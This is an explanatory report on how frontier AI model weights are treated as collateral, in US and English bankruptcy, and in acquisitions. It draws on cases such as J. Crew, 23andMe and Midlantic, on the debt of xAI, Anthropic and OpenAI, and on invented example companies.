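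The best-known case involved J. Crew, an American clothing retailer. In December 2016 it moved about 72% of the rights to its US trademarks, which it valued at $250 million, to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Its loan agreement let it invest limited sums in subsidiaries that had not guaranteed the loan. Another clause let those subsidiaries pass on what they received to an "unrestricted" subsidiary, which the agreement's limits did not cover. In 2017 J. Crew moved the rest of the trademarks and used them to back new notes, which it exchanged for debt that its holding company owed. Most of the original lenders agreed to amend the loan, and some of the others sued. J. Crew filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

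ModelCo could do the same with weights. Suppose it has guaranteed the $4 billion loan and pledged everything it owns. It moves the weights to a new subsidiary, NewCo, under a clause that releases the lien. NewCo borrows $2 billion against the weights, and the group spends the money on a training run that fails. When the weights sell for $3 billion, NewCo's lenders take $2 billion and the remaining $1 billion goes to ModelCo. If the banks have a lien on ModelCo's shares in NewCo, they get that $1 billion, compared with the $3 billion they would have got without the transfer.

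Since J. Crew, many lenders have asked for a "J. Crew blocker", a covenant (a promise in the loan agreement) that forbids the borrower from moving important intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary. Lenders can also cap the value of permitted transfers, but a cap would work poorly for weights because a new frontier model has no market price. A borrower that wanted to transfer a model under a $250 million cap could probably get a valuation low enough to do so.

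Even a good blocker may miss the easiest workaround, which is to have NewCo train the next model. J. Crew had to move its trademarks to borrow against them because they kept their value from year to year, whereas ModelCo could keep its pledged weights, which would lose most of their value within a year or two. The banks would have no claim on the new weights. To prevent this, lenders would need every group company that trains models to guarantee the loan and pledge what it makes. They would also need to restrict exclusive licences, because a long one to NewCo could transfer most of the value without transferring ownership.

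### When a court can undo the transfer

Fraudulent-transfer law lets a court undo some transfers that harm creditors, even when there was no fraud. A creditor, or a trustee acting for all creditors in bankruptcy, can win by proving that the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. They can also win without proving intent if the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value and was already insolvent, or if it received less than that value and the deal left it insolvent or with too little capital. Federal bankruptcy law generally covers transfers made in the previous two years, and most state laws cover the previous four.

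The banks would have a mixed case against ModelCo. ModelCo received shares in NewCo in return for its weights, and those shares were worth $3 billion before NewCo borrowed. NewCo then owed $2 billion but also had $2 billion in cash. The banks lost money only when the group spent the cash, and a failed training run is a bad investment, not a fraudulent transfer. The banks would have a much stronger claim if NewCo had paid the $2 billion to the parent's shareholders instead.

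The suppliers could use the same law against the banks. When ModelCo guaranteed its parent's loan, it took on a debt of $4 billion and pledged an asset worth $3 billion, so a court would ask what it got in return. ModelCo received a lot if the parent spent the loan on training ModelCo's model, but almost nothing if the parent bought back its own shares. If the court cancelled both the guarantee and the lien, the suppliers would again get $1 billion and the banks $2 billion. Many guarantees limit the subsidiary's liability to the largest amount that a court would uphold, in an attempt to avoid this outcome.

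These lawsuits are about money and usually take years. A court that undoes a transfer can order NewCo to return the weights, but by then NewCo may have licensed them widely or trained several successor models, and the order would not remove copies that others already have.

### xAI's secured debt

xAI borrowed $5 billion in 2025, before SpaceX bought it. Fortune (2025) reported that the package, launched in June, was for general corporate purposes and could help finance the Colossus data centre. According to the Deccan Herald, xAI completed the borrowing alongside a separate $5 billion sale of equity.

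Most of the money came from notes issued by two companies, X.AI LLC and X.AI Co Issuer Corp. Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*, an announcement by the law firm that advised the placement agents, describes 12.5% notes due in 2030. At that rate, xAI owed $375 million a year in interest on the notes alone, so investors evidently considered them risky even with collateral. The firm's other announcement, *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*, describes a first-lien loan to X.AI LLC, which X.AI Corp. wholly owned.

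Neither announcement lists the collateral. Lenders to a company with a high risk of default often take a lien on nearly everything the borrower and its guarantors own, so the collateral may have included Grok's weights. A broad lien would have covered the weights if X.AI LLC owned them, but if X.AI Corp. or another affiliate did, the lenders would have needed a pledge from that company too.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported in March that Morgan Stanley had told lenders to X and xAI to expect repayment in full. Repayment would normally release the liens. SpaceX then went public, obtained investment-grade credit ratings and sold $25 billion of bonds in June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Companies with such ratings usually borrow without pledging assets. If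 a subsidiary still owns Grok's weights and has not guaranteed the bonds, SpaceX's bondholders rank behind that subsidiary's own creditors, as the banks do in the first row of the ModelCo table.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's credit lines

In September 2026 a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley gave Anthropic a five-year, $15 billion revolving credit facility, which the company can draw on and repay as it likes. The Business Times reports that the deal included guarantees and liens, which the banks will release if two of the three main rating agencies rate Anthropic as investment grade. None of the three had published a rating when Anthropic filed to go public in October.

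The newspaper does not identify the pledged assets. They could include Claude's weights, since lenders commonly take liens on a borrower's intellectual property, but banks sometimes agree to exclude assets the borrower considers too sensitive. The release clause would end any lien on the weights if Anthropic became a safe borrower, but the lien would remain if the company struggled and a default became more likely.

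Anthropic probably owns Claude's weights directly, rather than through a ModelCo that would keep them apart from its other debts. Its unsecured creditors would all have equal claims on whatever remained after the secured banks were paid. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts the company's contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, mostly future payments for computing that Anthropic has not yet used. Those payments are not debts today, but suppliers could claim damages if Anthropic broke the contracts, which could add greatly to the unsecured claims. Anthropic looks unlikely to default for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and it has since raised more than $100 billion in its public offering.

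Less is public about OpenAI's borrowing. Finance News Network's *Anthropic secures US$2.5bn credit facility as Wall Street deepens AI investment spree* reports that OpenAI arranged a $4 billion revolving credit facility in October 2024, with an option to add $2 billion. Press accounts at the time described the facility as unsecured, but OpenAI's later borrowing may have different terms.

### Why lenders prefer chips

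Two companies that exist only to own chips are raising $98 billion for hardware that Anthropic will rent, more than six times the size of Anthropic's credit facility. The first deal, Big Sky, raised $35 billion. In the second, the banks and the investment firm Blackstone are providing $63 billion to a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom.

Chips avoid most of the problems that make weights poor collateral. They are standard products with a resale market, a lender can count them, and a buyer can use them without hiring the previous owner's engineers. Like weights, they lose value quickly, but income from a rental contract can repay much of the loan before that happens.

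Putting the chips in a separate company keeps them away from the developer's other creditors and can make borrowing much cheaper. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* gives the example of CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity and has a junk credit rating. Late in 2026, some of its ordinary bonds yielded about 16.7%. Yet banks were offering a loan to a separate CoreWeave entity at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and expected the loan to get an investment-grade rating. The collateral was chips that Meta had contracted to use, so lenders were in effect relying more on Meta's credit than on CoreWeave's.

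SpaceX uses a similar arrangement for $43 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, the Saturn Funding Trust buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX for five years. The trust belongs to WHCO, a lending company. SpaceX must make every quarterly payment even if the chips break or become obsolete, and it pays all running costs. Some lenders worried that SpaceX might put the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them. SpaceX said it would use them only on Earth, but it is unclear whether the contract requires this.

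Ridley and Silnicki explain that a bankruptcy court may decide that a deal labeled a lease was really a loan. If a court decided that here, SpaceX would own the chips and the trust would have only a lien, which other creditors could defeat if the trust had not perfected it. Leasing companies often file a financing statement as a precaution.

Suppliers sometimes take on part of the lenders' risk. If Anthropic stops paying rent in the $63 billion deal and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will make up the difference, according to UA.News. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion, bringing the total recovered to $36.25 billion. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA thought the chips in this deal would be harder to rent out again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use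 them, which may explain why lenders wanted the guarantee.

Broadcom's guarantee resembles ModelCo's, except that it comes from the supplier rather than the developer's subsidiary. It protects the lenders, but Anthropic would still owe the unpaid rent, and Broadcom would probably try to recover its $16.25 billion from Anthropic. Both claims would be against the company that probably owns Claude's weights. Chip lenders could therefore still reach the value of the weights even though the chips are owned separately, but only as ordinary creditors, behind anyone with a lien.

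Chip lenders can also stop a model from running, even if they have no right to it. If they repossess the machines that run Claude, Anthropic still owns the weights but needs other machines to use them. A repossessed server may contain a disk with the weights on it, though the lenders have no right to copy them. A careful developer would make sure its lease lets it erase every disk before the machines leave the building, and would keep the weights on those disks encrypted in case it can't erase them in time.

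## What happens to the weights if the company goes bankrupt?

In a US bankruptcy, the weights usually stay with the company while it looks for money or a buyer, and then go to whoever offers the creditors the best deal. The judge will enforce laws that restrict the sale, but few such laws apply to model weights. A buyer can usually acquire the weights without taking on the developer's safety promises. Partners with a licence to use the weights are better protected. None of the leading developers looks close to bankruptcy, although OpenAI depends heavily on investors to cover its losses.

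### The filing and the estate

A company starts a bankruptcy case by filing a petition with a federal court. It can use Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself, or Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells its assets and closes it. Creditors can sometimes force a company into bankruptcy, but not a nonprofit, so they could do this to OpenAI Group but not to the OpenAI Foundation that controls it.

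Under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, almost everything the company owns becomes part of its bankruptcy estate, wherever it is and whoever is holding it. If the hypothetical company Harrow Models files for bankruptcy, its estate includes the weights on Dunmore's machines. If only its parent files, the estate includes the parent's shares in Harrow Models but not the weights. Whoever runs the parent's case could still use those shares to replace Harrow Models' directors, and the new directors could sell the model.

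Harrow Models can't easily contract out of this. A clause that gives the weights to a safety institute if the company goes bankrupt is normally unenforceable, because the Bankruptcy Code overrides terms that take away a company's property for becoming insolvent or filing for bankruptcy. But the bankruptcy estate gets only the rights the company had. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues) warns that AI companies may find they have little to sell, because many have only adapted a model they license from someone else.

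### The automatic stay

The bankruptcy filing immediately triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from collecting old debts or seizing the company's property. Suppose Harrow Models owes Dunmore $200 million for hosting. Dunmore still has the weights on its machines, but it may not sell them, or delete them to pressure Harrow Models. It must generally continue hosting them while Harrow Models decides whether to keep the contract, as long as Harrow Models pays for hosting after the filing.

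A bank with a lien on the weights also has to wait, but it can ask the judge to lift the stay or to protect the bank if its collateral loses value. Weights lose value quickly, so the bank has a strong argument for monthly payments or an early sale. An early sale leaves less time to find a buyer that can keep the model safe.

The estate pays for security during the case. The law ranks the cost of preserving the estate's property ahead of ordinary debts from before the bankruptcy, so guards and security engineers can expect to be paid if there is any money. That money comes from customers or a new loan. Chafetz and colleagues note that lenders who make these loans often want liens on substantially all the company's assets, and that unclear ownership may make it hard to borrow. These lenders also usually insist on approving a budget, so they may in effect decide how many people guard the weights.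 If an earlier lender has a lien on the weights, the estate can sometimes charge that lender for the cost of protecting them, though lenders often negotiate a waiver of this right.

### Who runs the company

In Chapter 11 the existing managers normally stay in charge, but they act for the estate and must get as much value as they can for creditors, and for shareholders if anything remains after the debts. Independent directors can take over when a manager has a conflict of interest. They did so at the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in 2025, according to *In re 23andMe Holding Co.* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri). Its co-founder and chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, wanted to buy the business herself. If managers commit fraud or grossly mismanage the company, a judge can also replace them with a trustee.

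It is unclear how much a public benefit corporation's purpose counts at this stage. Suppose Harrow Models were such a corporation, and its directors preferred a $2 billion bid from a careful buyer to a $3 billion bid from a careless one. If the lower bid left creditors unpaid, they would object that the directors were spending creditors' money on a public purpose. If both bids paid creditors in full, only shareholders would receive less from the lower bid, and they had bought shares in a company with that purpose. So the directors probably have more freedom to put safety first the closer the company is to being able to pay its debts.

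### The auction and the sale

The company's managers usually hire an investment bank, ask the judge to approve bidding rules, and give serious bidders access to confidential information. Careful bidders will want to see dangerous-capability evaluations and red-team records. The losing bidders, some of them competitors, will then know where the model is weak, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements.

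After the auction, the managers ask the judge to approve the sale to the winning bidder under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. The buyer can take the weights "free and clear", which means most earlier claims attach to the sale money instead. A lender with a lien can bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. If someone appeals but does not get the sale put on hold, a higher court generally can't take the weights back from a buyer that acted in good faith.

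When the sale closes, the estate stops paying for security and the buyer decides how much to spend on it. The estate, Dunmore and any other hosts may still have copies of the weights, so a well-drafted sale order would require them to delete their copies and confirm the deletion.

A free-and-clear order doesn't protect the buyer from liability for what it does after the sale. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) warns that a buyer could infringe copyright by using a model that the bankrupt company trained on unlicensed material. The law firm also says it is unsettled whether a model remains lawful to use if the owners of its training data cancel their licences. These risks would lower the price and deter a large American company more than a buyer that US copyright owners would struggle to sue, which is a bad way to select a new owner for a frontier model.

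A bankrupt AI developer's internal records may also be dangerous to sell. Spencer Fane describes a market for bankrupt companies' chat archives, code discussions and emails, which AI developers want as training data. *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* (Lowenthal and Black, 2026) reports that Google won an auction for such records from Spirit Airlines in August 2026 with a bid of $10 million, ahead of $7.5 million from the AI company Mercor. The sale still needed court approval, and labour groups had objected over employees' personal information. An AI developer's archive would contain its staff's discussions of how to break its safeguards, and a trustee could sell these red-team records thinking they were only old chat messages.

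### Liquidation, reorganisation and English administration

Reorganisation under Chapter 11 is usually safer for the weights than liquidation under Chapter 7. The company keeps at least some of its staff, and its safety assets stay together. Creditors vote on a plan that may cancel some debts and give them shares in exchange, so the company may change owners, but it still owns the weights. A Chapter 11 case can also end in a sale of everything, as 23andMe's did, or become a Chapter 7 case if the company runs out of money.

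In a Chapter 7 case, the trustee can run the business only with the court's permission and for a limited time. Most of the company's engineers will leave. The trustee, who is probably a lawyer or an accountant with no experience of AI, has to use whatever cash is left to pay for guarding the weights, and has to sell them before they lose their value.

English administration has the same general aims as Chapter 11, but if Harrow Models were an English company, an administrator (a licensed insolvency practitioner) would take control from its directors. The administrator must first consider rescuing the company, then getting creditors a better result than an immediate liquidation would. Administrators often negotiate a sale in advance and complete it on the day they take office, normally without a judge's approval. Such a "pre-pack" gives employees little time to leave and thieves little time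 to exploit the confusion, but regulators and safety groups may hear about it only afterwards. English law has no equivalent of the special protection that US bankruptcy law gives licensees.

| | Chapter 11 | Chapter 7 | English administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Usually the existing managers | A trustee | An administrator |
| Whose interests come first | Creditors, then shareholders | Creditors, then shareholders | Creditors as a whole |
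| Who pays for security | The estate, from revenue or a new loan | The estate, from remaining cash | The company, as a cost of the administration |
| Does a court review the sale? | Yes, after notice to creditors | Yes, after notice to creditors | Usually not |

### What happens to safety promises

Suppose Harrow Models has agreed by contract to let Ostrey, an invented safety institute, test every new model before release. If Harrow goes bankrupt while both sides still have duties to perform, it can either keep the contract or reject it. Rejection counts as a breach, so Ostrey can claim damages, but it ranks with the other unsecured creditors. If a court valued Ostrey's loss at $1 million and those creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, Ostrey would get $200,000 and no access to the models. A court might well value the loss at zero, because the tests protect the public, which has no contract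 with Harrow.

Ostrey might ask a court to order Harrow Models to perform the contract. Courts disagree about when a right to such an order survives bankruptcy, and the Bankruptcy Code treats many of these rights as claims for money. Ostrey would probably have a better chance of enforcing a promise by Harrow not to do something, such as release a model without its classifiers, because keeping that promise costs the estate nothing directly. But a buyer of the weights can decline to take over the contract, which leaves Ostrey with its claim against a company that no longer has the model.

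A published safety policy is weaker still, because it is usually not a contract and the buyer never adopted it. Section 363 expressly restricts sales of personal information that conflict with a company's privacy policy, but Congress has made no such rule for safety policies. Even that restriction applies only to the formal privacy policy in effect on the day of filing, according to the 23andMe judge, so a company can loosen its policy just before it files.

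### What a licensed partner keeps

Section 365(n) protects companies that have licensed "intellectual property" from a bankrupt owner. Suppose Dunmore, which hosts the weights, has also bought a licence to run Harrow's model for its own customers until 2032, and Harrow Models rejects the licence.

Dunmore has to show that it licensed intellectual property. The Code's definition includes trade secrets, to the extent that other law protects them, so Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret weights probably qualifies. But if Harrow Models had let its security lapse, the buyer could argue that the weights were no longer a trade secret and that section 365(n) did not apply.

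If the section does apply, Dunmore can either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the term. If it keeps them, it must go on paying royalties without deducting what Harrow Models owes it. It may use the weights as they were on the day of the filing, and if the contract entitled it to a copy, it can still demand one. But Harrow Models no longer has to fix the model, update its classifiers or supply the next version, so by 2032 Dunmore could be running a six-year-old model whose weaknesses are widely known.

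If OpenAI failed, Microsoft might have little to pay to keep its licence, since it no longer gives OpenAI a share of its revenue.

Castell, which only sends questions to Harrow's model through an API, is much worse off. Baker Donelson doubts that a contract for access to a service counts as a licence of intellectual property. If it doesn't, Castell could rely only on *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that rejection does not cancel rights a company has already granted. That would preserve Castell's right to send questions, but the right would be worthless if nobody was running the model.

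Baker Donelson also writes that a free-and-clear sale generally cannot remove a licensee's rights under section 365(n). Dunmore should still object to any sale order that doesn't mention its licence, because in *Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel* (2003) a federal appeals court let a sale end the similar rights of a tenant that had not objected.

The rules are different if the licensee goes bankrupt. Suppose Harrow Labs goes bankrupt and wants to sell its licence from Harrow Models to an unrelated company. The Code overrides contract terms that forbid the transfer, but not laws that forbid it, such as those for nonexclusive patent and copyright licences. In the federal circuits that include Delaware and California, a bankrupt company can't even keep such a licence for its own use if the owner objects. Whether trade secret law has the same effect is much less clear. A judge could therefore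 let Harrow Labs sell its licence, and with it a copy of the weights, to a company that Harrow Models would never have chosen.

### How a court handled 23andMe's genetic data

23andMe had DNA data on about 13 million customers. In 2023 hackers accessed the personal data of about 7 million people, and the resulting legal claims helped push the company into Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2025. Its managers proposed to sell nearly all its assets, including the data.

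Seven bidders took part in a three-day auction in May. Bidding started at $52 million and ended with a $256 million bid from Regeneron, a drug company. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that Wojcicki had set up and funded to buy the business, was the runner-up at $146 million. TTAM then offered $305 million, which led to a final round in June, in which Regeneron did not bid again.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale at first, mostly on privacy grounds, and five kept up their opposition. California's lawyer told the court that "this is a sale of DNA to a third party" (Insurance Journal, 2025). A court-appointed privacy ombudsman recommended that the company get separate consent from each customer, but the recommendation was not binding, and Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale at the end of June without that condition.

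To win approval, TTAM had promised to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, always let customers delete their data, share no personal information with insurers and accept limits on future sales. It had also promised to set up an independent privacy board within 90 days and offer jobs to all the employees. Judge Walsh wrote that the deal sold customer data "only in a technical sense", since the same people would go on running the same business, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025).

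In its bankruptcy case, 23andMe argued that bankruptcy law freed it from state restrictions on selling genetic data because its privacy policy allowed a sale. Judge Walsh disagreed. Laws that forbid or limit the transfer of firearms, human organs or controlled substances still apply when the seller is bankrupt, and he found no reason to treat personal data differently. If Congress or a state restricted the sale of dangerous model weights, a bankrupt developer would therefore normally have to comply.

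But the parties had also found that they could avoid such laws by using a reorganisation plan to make TTAM the owner of 23andMe itself. The data would have stayed with 23andMe, so the state laws on transfer would not have applied. Under the deal they chose, 23andMe would instead move its assets, including the data, into a new company and sell that company to TTAM. 23andMe preferred the sale because a plan would have taken several months and, by its own estimate, cost at least $20 million. A frontier developer could use the same kind of plan to avoid a law that restricted only transfers of weights.

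In other respects, 23andMe is a poor guide to a sale of weights. State privacy laws protected its customers, and they could withdraw from the deal by deleting their accounts, as about 1.9 million did after the filing. Many were also creditors because of the data breach, so the sale price would help compensate the people the sale put at risk. A dangerous model mostly threatens people with no connection to the company, who can't protect themselves by deleting an account and have no claim in the bankruptcy.

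23andMe also had a founder who could afford to buy it back. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion when it went public, according to The Tech Portal. Even after losing 95% of that value, it would cost about $55 billion, roughly 180 times what TTAM paid for 23andMe. The likely bidders would be governments and very large technology companies, which have their own staff and policies and so less reason to keep Anthropic's.

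The privacy rules could separate a model from its safeguards. Baker Donelson notes that logs of users' conversations often contain personal information, so a court may limit their sale. Monitoring systems depend on these logs to recognise known attackers. The buyer might therefore receive the weights immediately but get the logs late or not at all.

### What else could stop an unsafe sale

Despite the automatic stay, a government agency may enforce health and safety laws against a bankrupt company and get a court order to make it comply, though the agency can't collect a money judgment. If a state required developers to guard their weights, its attorney general could insist that Harrow Models keep doing so at the estate's expense. This exemption gives regulators no new powers, so it helps only where a law already covers the danger. English regulators have less freedom, because even a prosecution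 may need the administrator's consent or the court's permission.

The estate can also abandon property that is worth less than it costs to keep. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a trustee had abandoned leaking containers of contaminated oil at a site in New York, removing the 24-hour guard and shutting off the fire-suppression system. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

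A trustee with no money might be tempted to do the same with an old model by leaving the file on Dunmore's disks and cancelling the security contract. *Midlantic* would probably not prevent this today. The trustee would have to be breaking a safety law, and the Court said that its exception did not cover speculative dangers. A judge could much more easily identify leaking oil as a hazard than a model that might help someone make a weapon. The decision also limits only abandonment, so it would not stop the trustee from selling the weights to a reckless buyer. If nobody wants to buy an old model, the safest course may be for the trustee to ask the court for permission to delete it.

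Export controls apply to a bankrupt seller as they do to any other. The Commerce Department could send a trustee the kind of letter it sent Anthropic in June 2026 and block a foreign sale within hours. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can also review a foreign company's purchase of a bankrupt American business. In 2012 the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction for A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker. The committee cleared the deal, but A123's military business went to an American buyer. Neither export controls nor the committee's reviews would do much to stop a domestic buyer who plans to switch off the safeguards.

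The judge can still refuse a sale that lacks a sound business reason, or prefer a lower bid that is better in other ways. Judges use this discretion mainly to protect creditors. According to Michigan Public (2025), Judge Walsh called a sale of genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers had not banned it. A judge would probably say much the same about selling weights.

Much also depends on whether anyone objects. Judge Walsh knew of only one earlier bankruptcy sale of genetic data, by the testing company Invitae in 2024. Nobody in that case objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman, so the court never considered the matter. In Harrow's case, Ostrey could object as a creditor if it had a contract, but the court might not hear a safety group with no claim.

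### Have any AI models been sold in bankruptcy?

No court has yet given guidance on the sale of a frontier model. The best-known AI company to fail is Builder.ai, a British-founded business that said its AI could build apps. Its US parent entered Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025. Chafetz and colleagues cite allegations that human programmers did much of the work the company attributed to AI. Baker Donelson concludes that the case was mostly about fraud and did little to settle how courts will treat weights.

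Lawyers' writing on the subject has the same gap. Chafetz and colleagues deliberately exclude companies that both develop and provide their own model, as all the leading developers do. Smaller AI companies will probably fail first, and most hold adapted models rather than frontier ones. Judges may therefore set the early precedents in cases where nobody has much reason to raise safety.

### How likely is it at the leading developers?

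Anthropic and OpenAI have very different finances, but both are more exposed to a downturn than other developers because neither has another large business to support it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion, depending on the report |
| Cash | $6.6 billion generated by operations in nine months | $45 billion expected to be used in 2026 |
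| Long-term spending | $895.4 billion committed, nearly all on computing | $856 billion planned on computing |

Anthropic could survive a very bad year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and raised $107.3 billion in November. That is about $239 billion in total, before fees and later spending, against commitments of $69.8 billion for the next 12 months. Sacra, an investment research company, reports that Anthropic's operations are also bringing in more cash than they use.

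The later years are less certain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments through 2030 at $447.5 billion, nearly twice that $239 billion. The rest has to come from customers or new borrowing. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts can't be cancelled, though The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that some agreements are conditional and may end up costing less. Bond fund managers expect the main agencies to rate Anthropic one or two notches below investment grade.

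If Anthropic failed, these contracts would make reorganisation more likely than liquidation. Chapter 11 would let it reject contracts for computing it no longer needed. The suppliers would then have claims for damages, which they would have to reduce by renting the machines to someone else. This could leave a smaller but viable business that still owned Claude. But it would need some of the same suppliers to keep Claude running, and they could use that dependence to influence who would own the company.

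OpenAI uses far more cash. It expects to use $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Press reports put its third-quarter loss at either $10.9 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026) or $13.5 billion (a Financial Times figure cited in Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). In July OpenAI showed investors a plan to spend $856 billion on computing, up from $600 billion in February, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The plan projected that the company would use $278 billion more cash than it took in.

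OpenAI can keep operating as long as investors fund its spending, and so far they have. It had no debt in June, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), so no bank could have forced it into bankruptcy over a missed loan payment. Its cloud suppliers could still do so if it stopped paying them. Because OpenAI spends so quickly, it could be in crisis within months if investors lost confidence, leaving very little time to find a careful buyer.

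Google and Meta could each abandon their AI work without going bankrupt. Google's parent, Alphabet, made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025 and Meta made about $60 billion, mostly from advertising. If either dropped its AI work, it would decide privately what to do with the weights, without a judge's involvement.

xAI has SpaceX behind it, which raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June. Investors were less sure about SpaceX's bonds, which fell sharply as soon as trading began despite their investment-grade rating, according to The Business Times. SpaceX is also not obliged to rescue xAI. If the subsidiary that owns Grok's weights has its own debts, SpaceX could let it go bankrupt and bid for the weights itself.

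These companies might not fail independently. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns xAI, so a collapse at Anthropic would hurt SpaceX. A general fall in demand for AI would also leave fewer bidders with the money and machines to run a frontier model. If several developers then tried to sell their weights at once, they would face the lowest prices and the fewest buyers.

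## Can a buyer get the weights, with or without buying the company?

A buyer can get the weights with or without buying the company. Buying the developer's shares or merging with it normally brings the whole company, including its debts, contracts and safety assets. The buyer can instead buy the weights as a separate asset, or license them and hire the staff. Either of these avoids most of the debts, but usually leaves the developer's safety promises with a company that has lost either the model or the people who ran it.

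### What passes on each route

| | Buying the shares | Merging | Buying chosen assets | Licensing and hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay in the company, which the buyer now controls | Stay in the company if it survives, otherwise pass to the buyer | Pass if the contract lists them | Seller keeps them; buyer gets a copy and permission to use it |
| Safety assets | Stay in the company | Go wherever the weights go | Pass only if the contract lists them | Pass only if the licence covers them |
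| Staff | Keep their employer | Usually keep their jobs at first | Need new job offers in the US | Buyer chooses whom to hire |
| Debts and contracts | Stay in the company | Stay in the company or pass to the buyer | Mostly stay with the seller | Stay with the seller |
| Published safety policy | Continues until the new owner changes it | Continues until the new owner changes it | Does not bind the buyer | Does not bind the buyer |
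| Who must agree | Each shareholder who sells | The boards and a majority of the developer's shareholders | The developer's board, and its shareholders if it sells nearly everything | The developer's managers or board, and each employee |
| Left behind | Nothing | Nothing | A company with cash, debts and unwanted assets | A company with its weights, cash and debts but few staff |

If Marlow, an invented cloud company, buys all the shares in Harrow Group, Harrow Models keeps its weights and its contract with the safety institute Ostrey. But Marlow can appoint new directors at once, and they can rewrite Harrow's published safety policy.

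Buying shares from thousands of people one at a time is impractical. A merger is easier because a majority vote binds everyone, and a shareholder who dislikes the price can usually do no more than ask a court to set a fair one. At Anthropic and OpenAI, holders of special voting rights may also have a say. Large US deals often use a "reverse triangular merger", which works like this:

1. Marlow creates an empty subsidiary.
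2. The subsidiary merges into Harrow Group and disappears.
3. Harrow Group's shareholders exchange their shares for cash or Marlow shares.
4. Marlow now owns Harrow Group, which keeps its property, contracts and debts.

In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that this kind of merger does not transfer the target's contracts, because the target still has them. A federal court in California had ruled the opposite way in a 1991 case about a software licence. Anyone who wants a say in a merger should therefore ask for a clause that mentions changes of control, since a ban on transfers may not be enough.

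An asset purchase lets Marlow buy the weights without taking on Harrow's debts, although a court may hold Marlow liable if it simply continues Harrow's business under a new name. Bankruptcy sales are usually asset purchases too, but with a court order that removes most earlier claims. Harrow may want to keep a misuse classifier that also protects its other models. If so, Marlow should ask for a copy and a licence.

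A licence needs the fewest approvals, and a buyer that also hires the company's staff can get almost everything. This nearly happened at OpenAI in November 2023, after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models. Fan and Nguyen recount that Microsoft offered to let Altman lead a new research lab, and that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow him. The employees said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for them all. If they had left, OpenAI's nonprofit board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Altman returned within days, under a new board.

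### SpaceX and xAI

When SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, Elon Musk already controlled both companies. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes in May, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, and converted each xAI share into 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) describes the deal as a reverse triangular merger, which the companies completed without consulting all their investors or getting an investment bank's opinion that the price was fair.

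Because xAI survived as a subsidiary, it could keep its weights, debts and contracts. Reuters' sources said the structure also protected SpaceX from xAI's legal liabilities while European authorities were investigating sexualised images made with Grok. That protection is limited, because SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries has guaranteed three equipment leases on which an xAI subsidiary must pay about $20.2 billion in total. The lessor is Valor Equity Partners, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board.

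xAI may not remain separate from SpaceX. In May, Musk announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" (Bernama, *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company*, 2026), but at the end of June a company called xAI LLC was still issuing the safety policy for Grok. If SpaceX dissolves the company that owns Grok's weights, it will probably take over the weights and have to pay or assume that company's debts.

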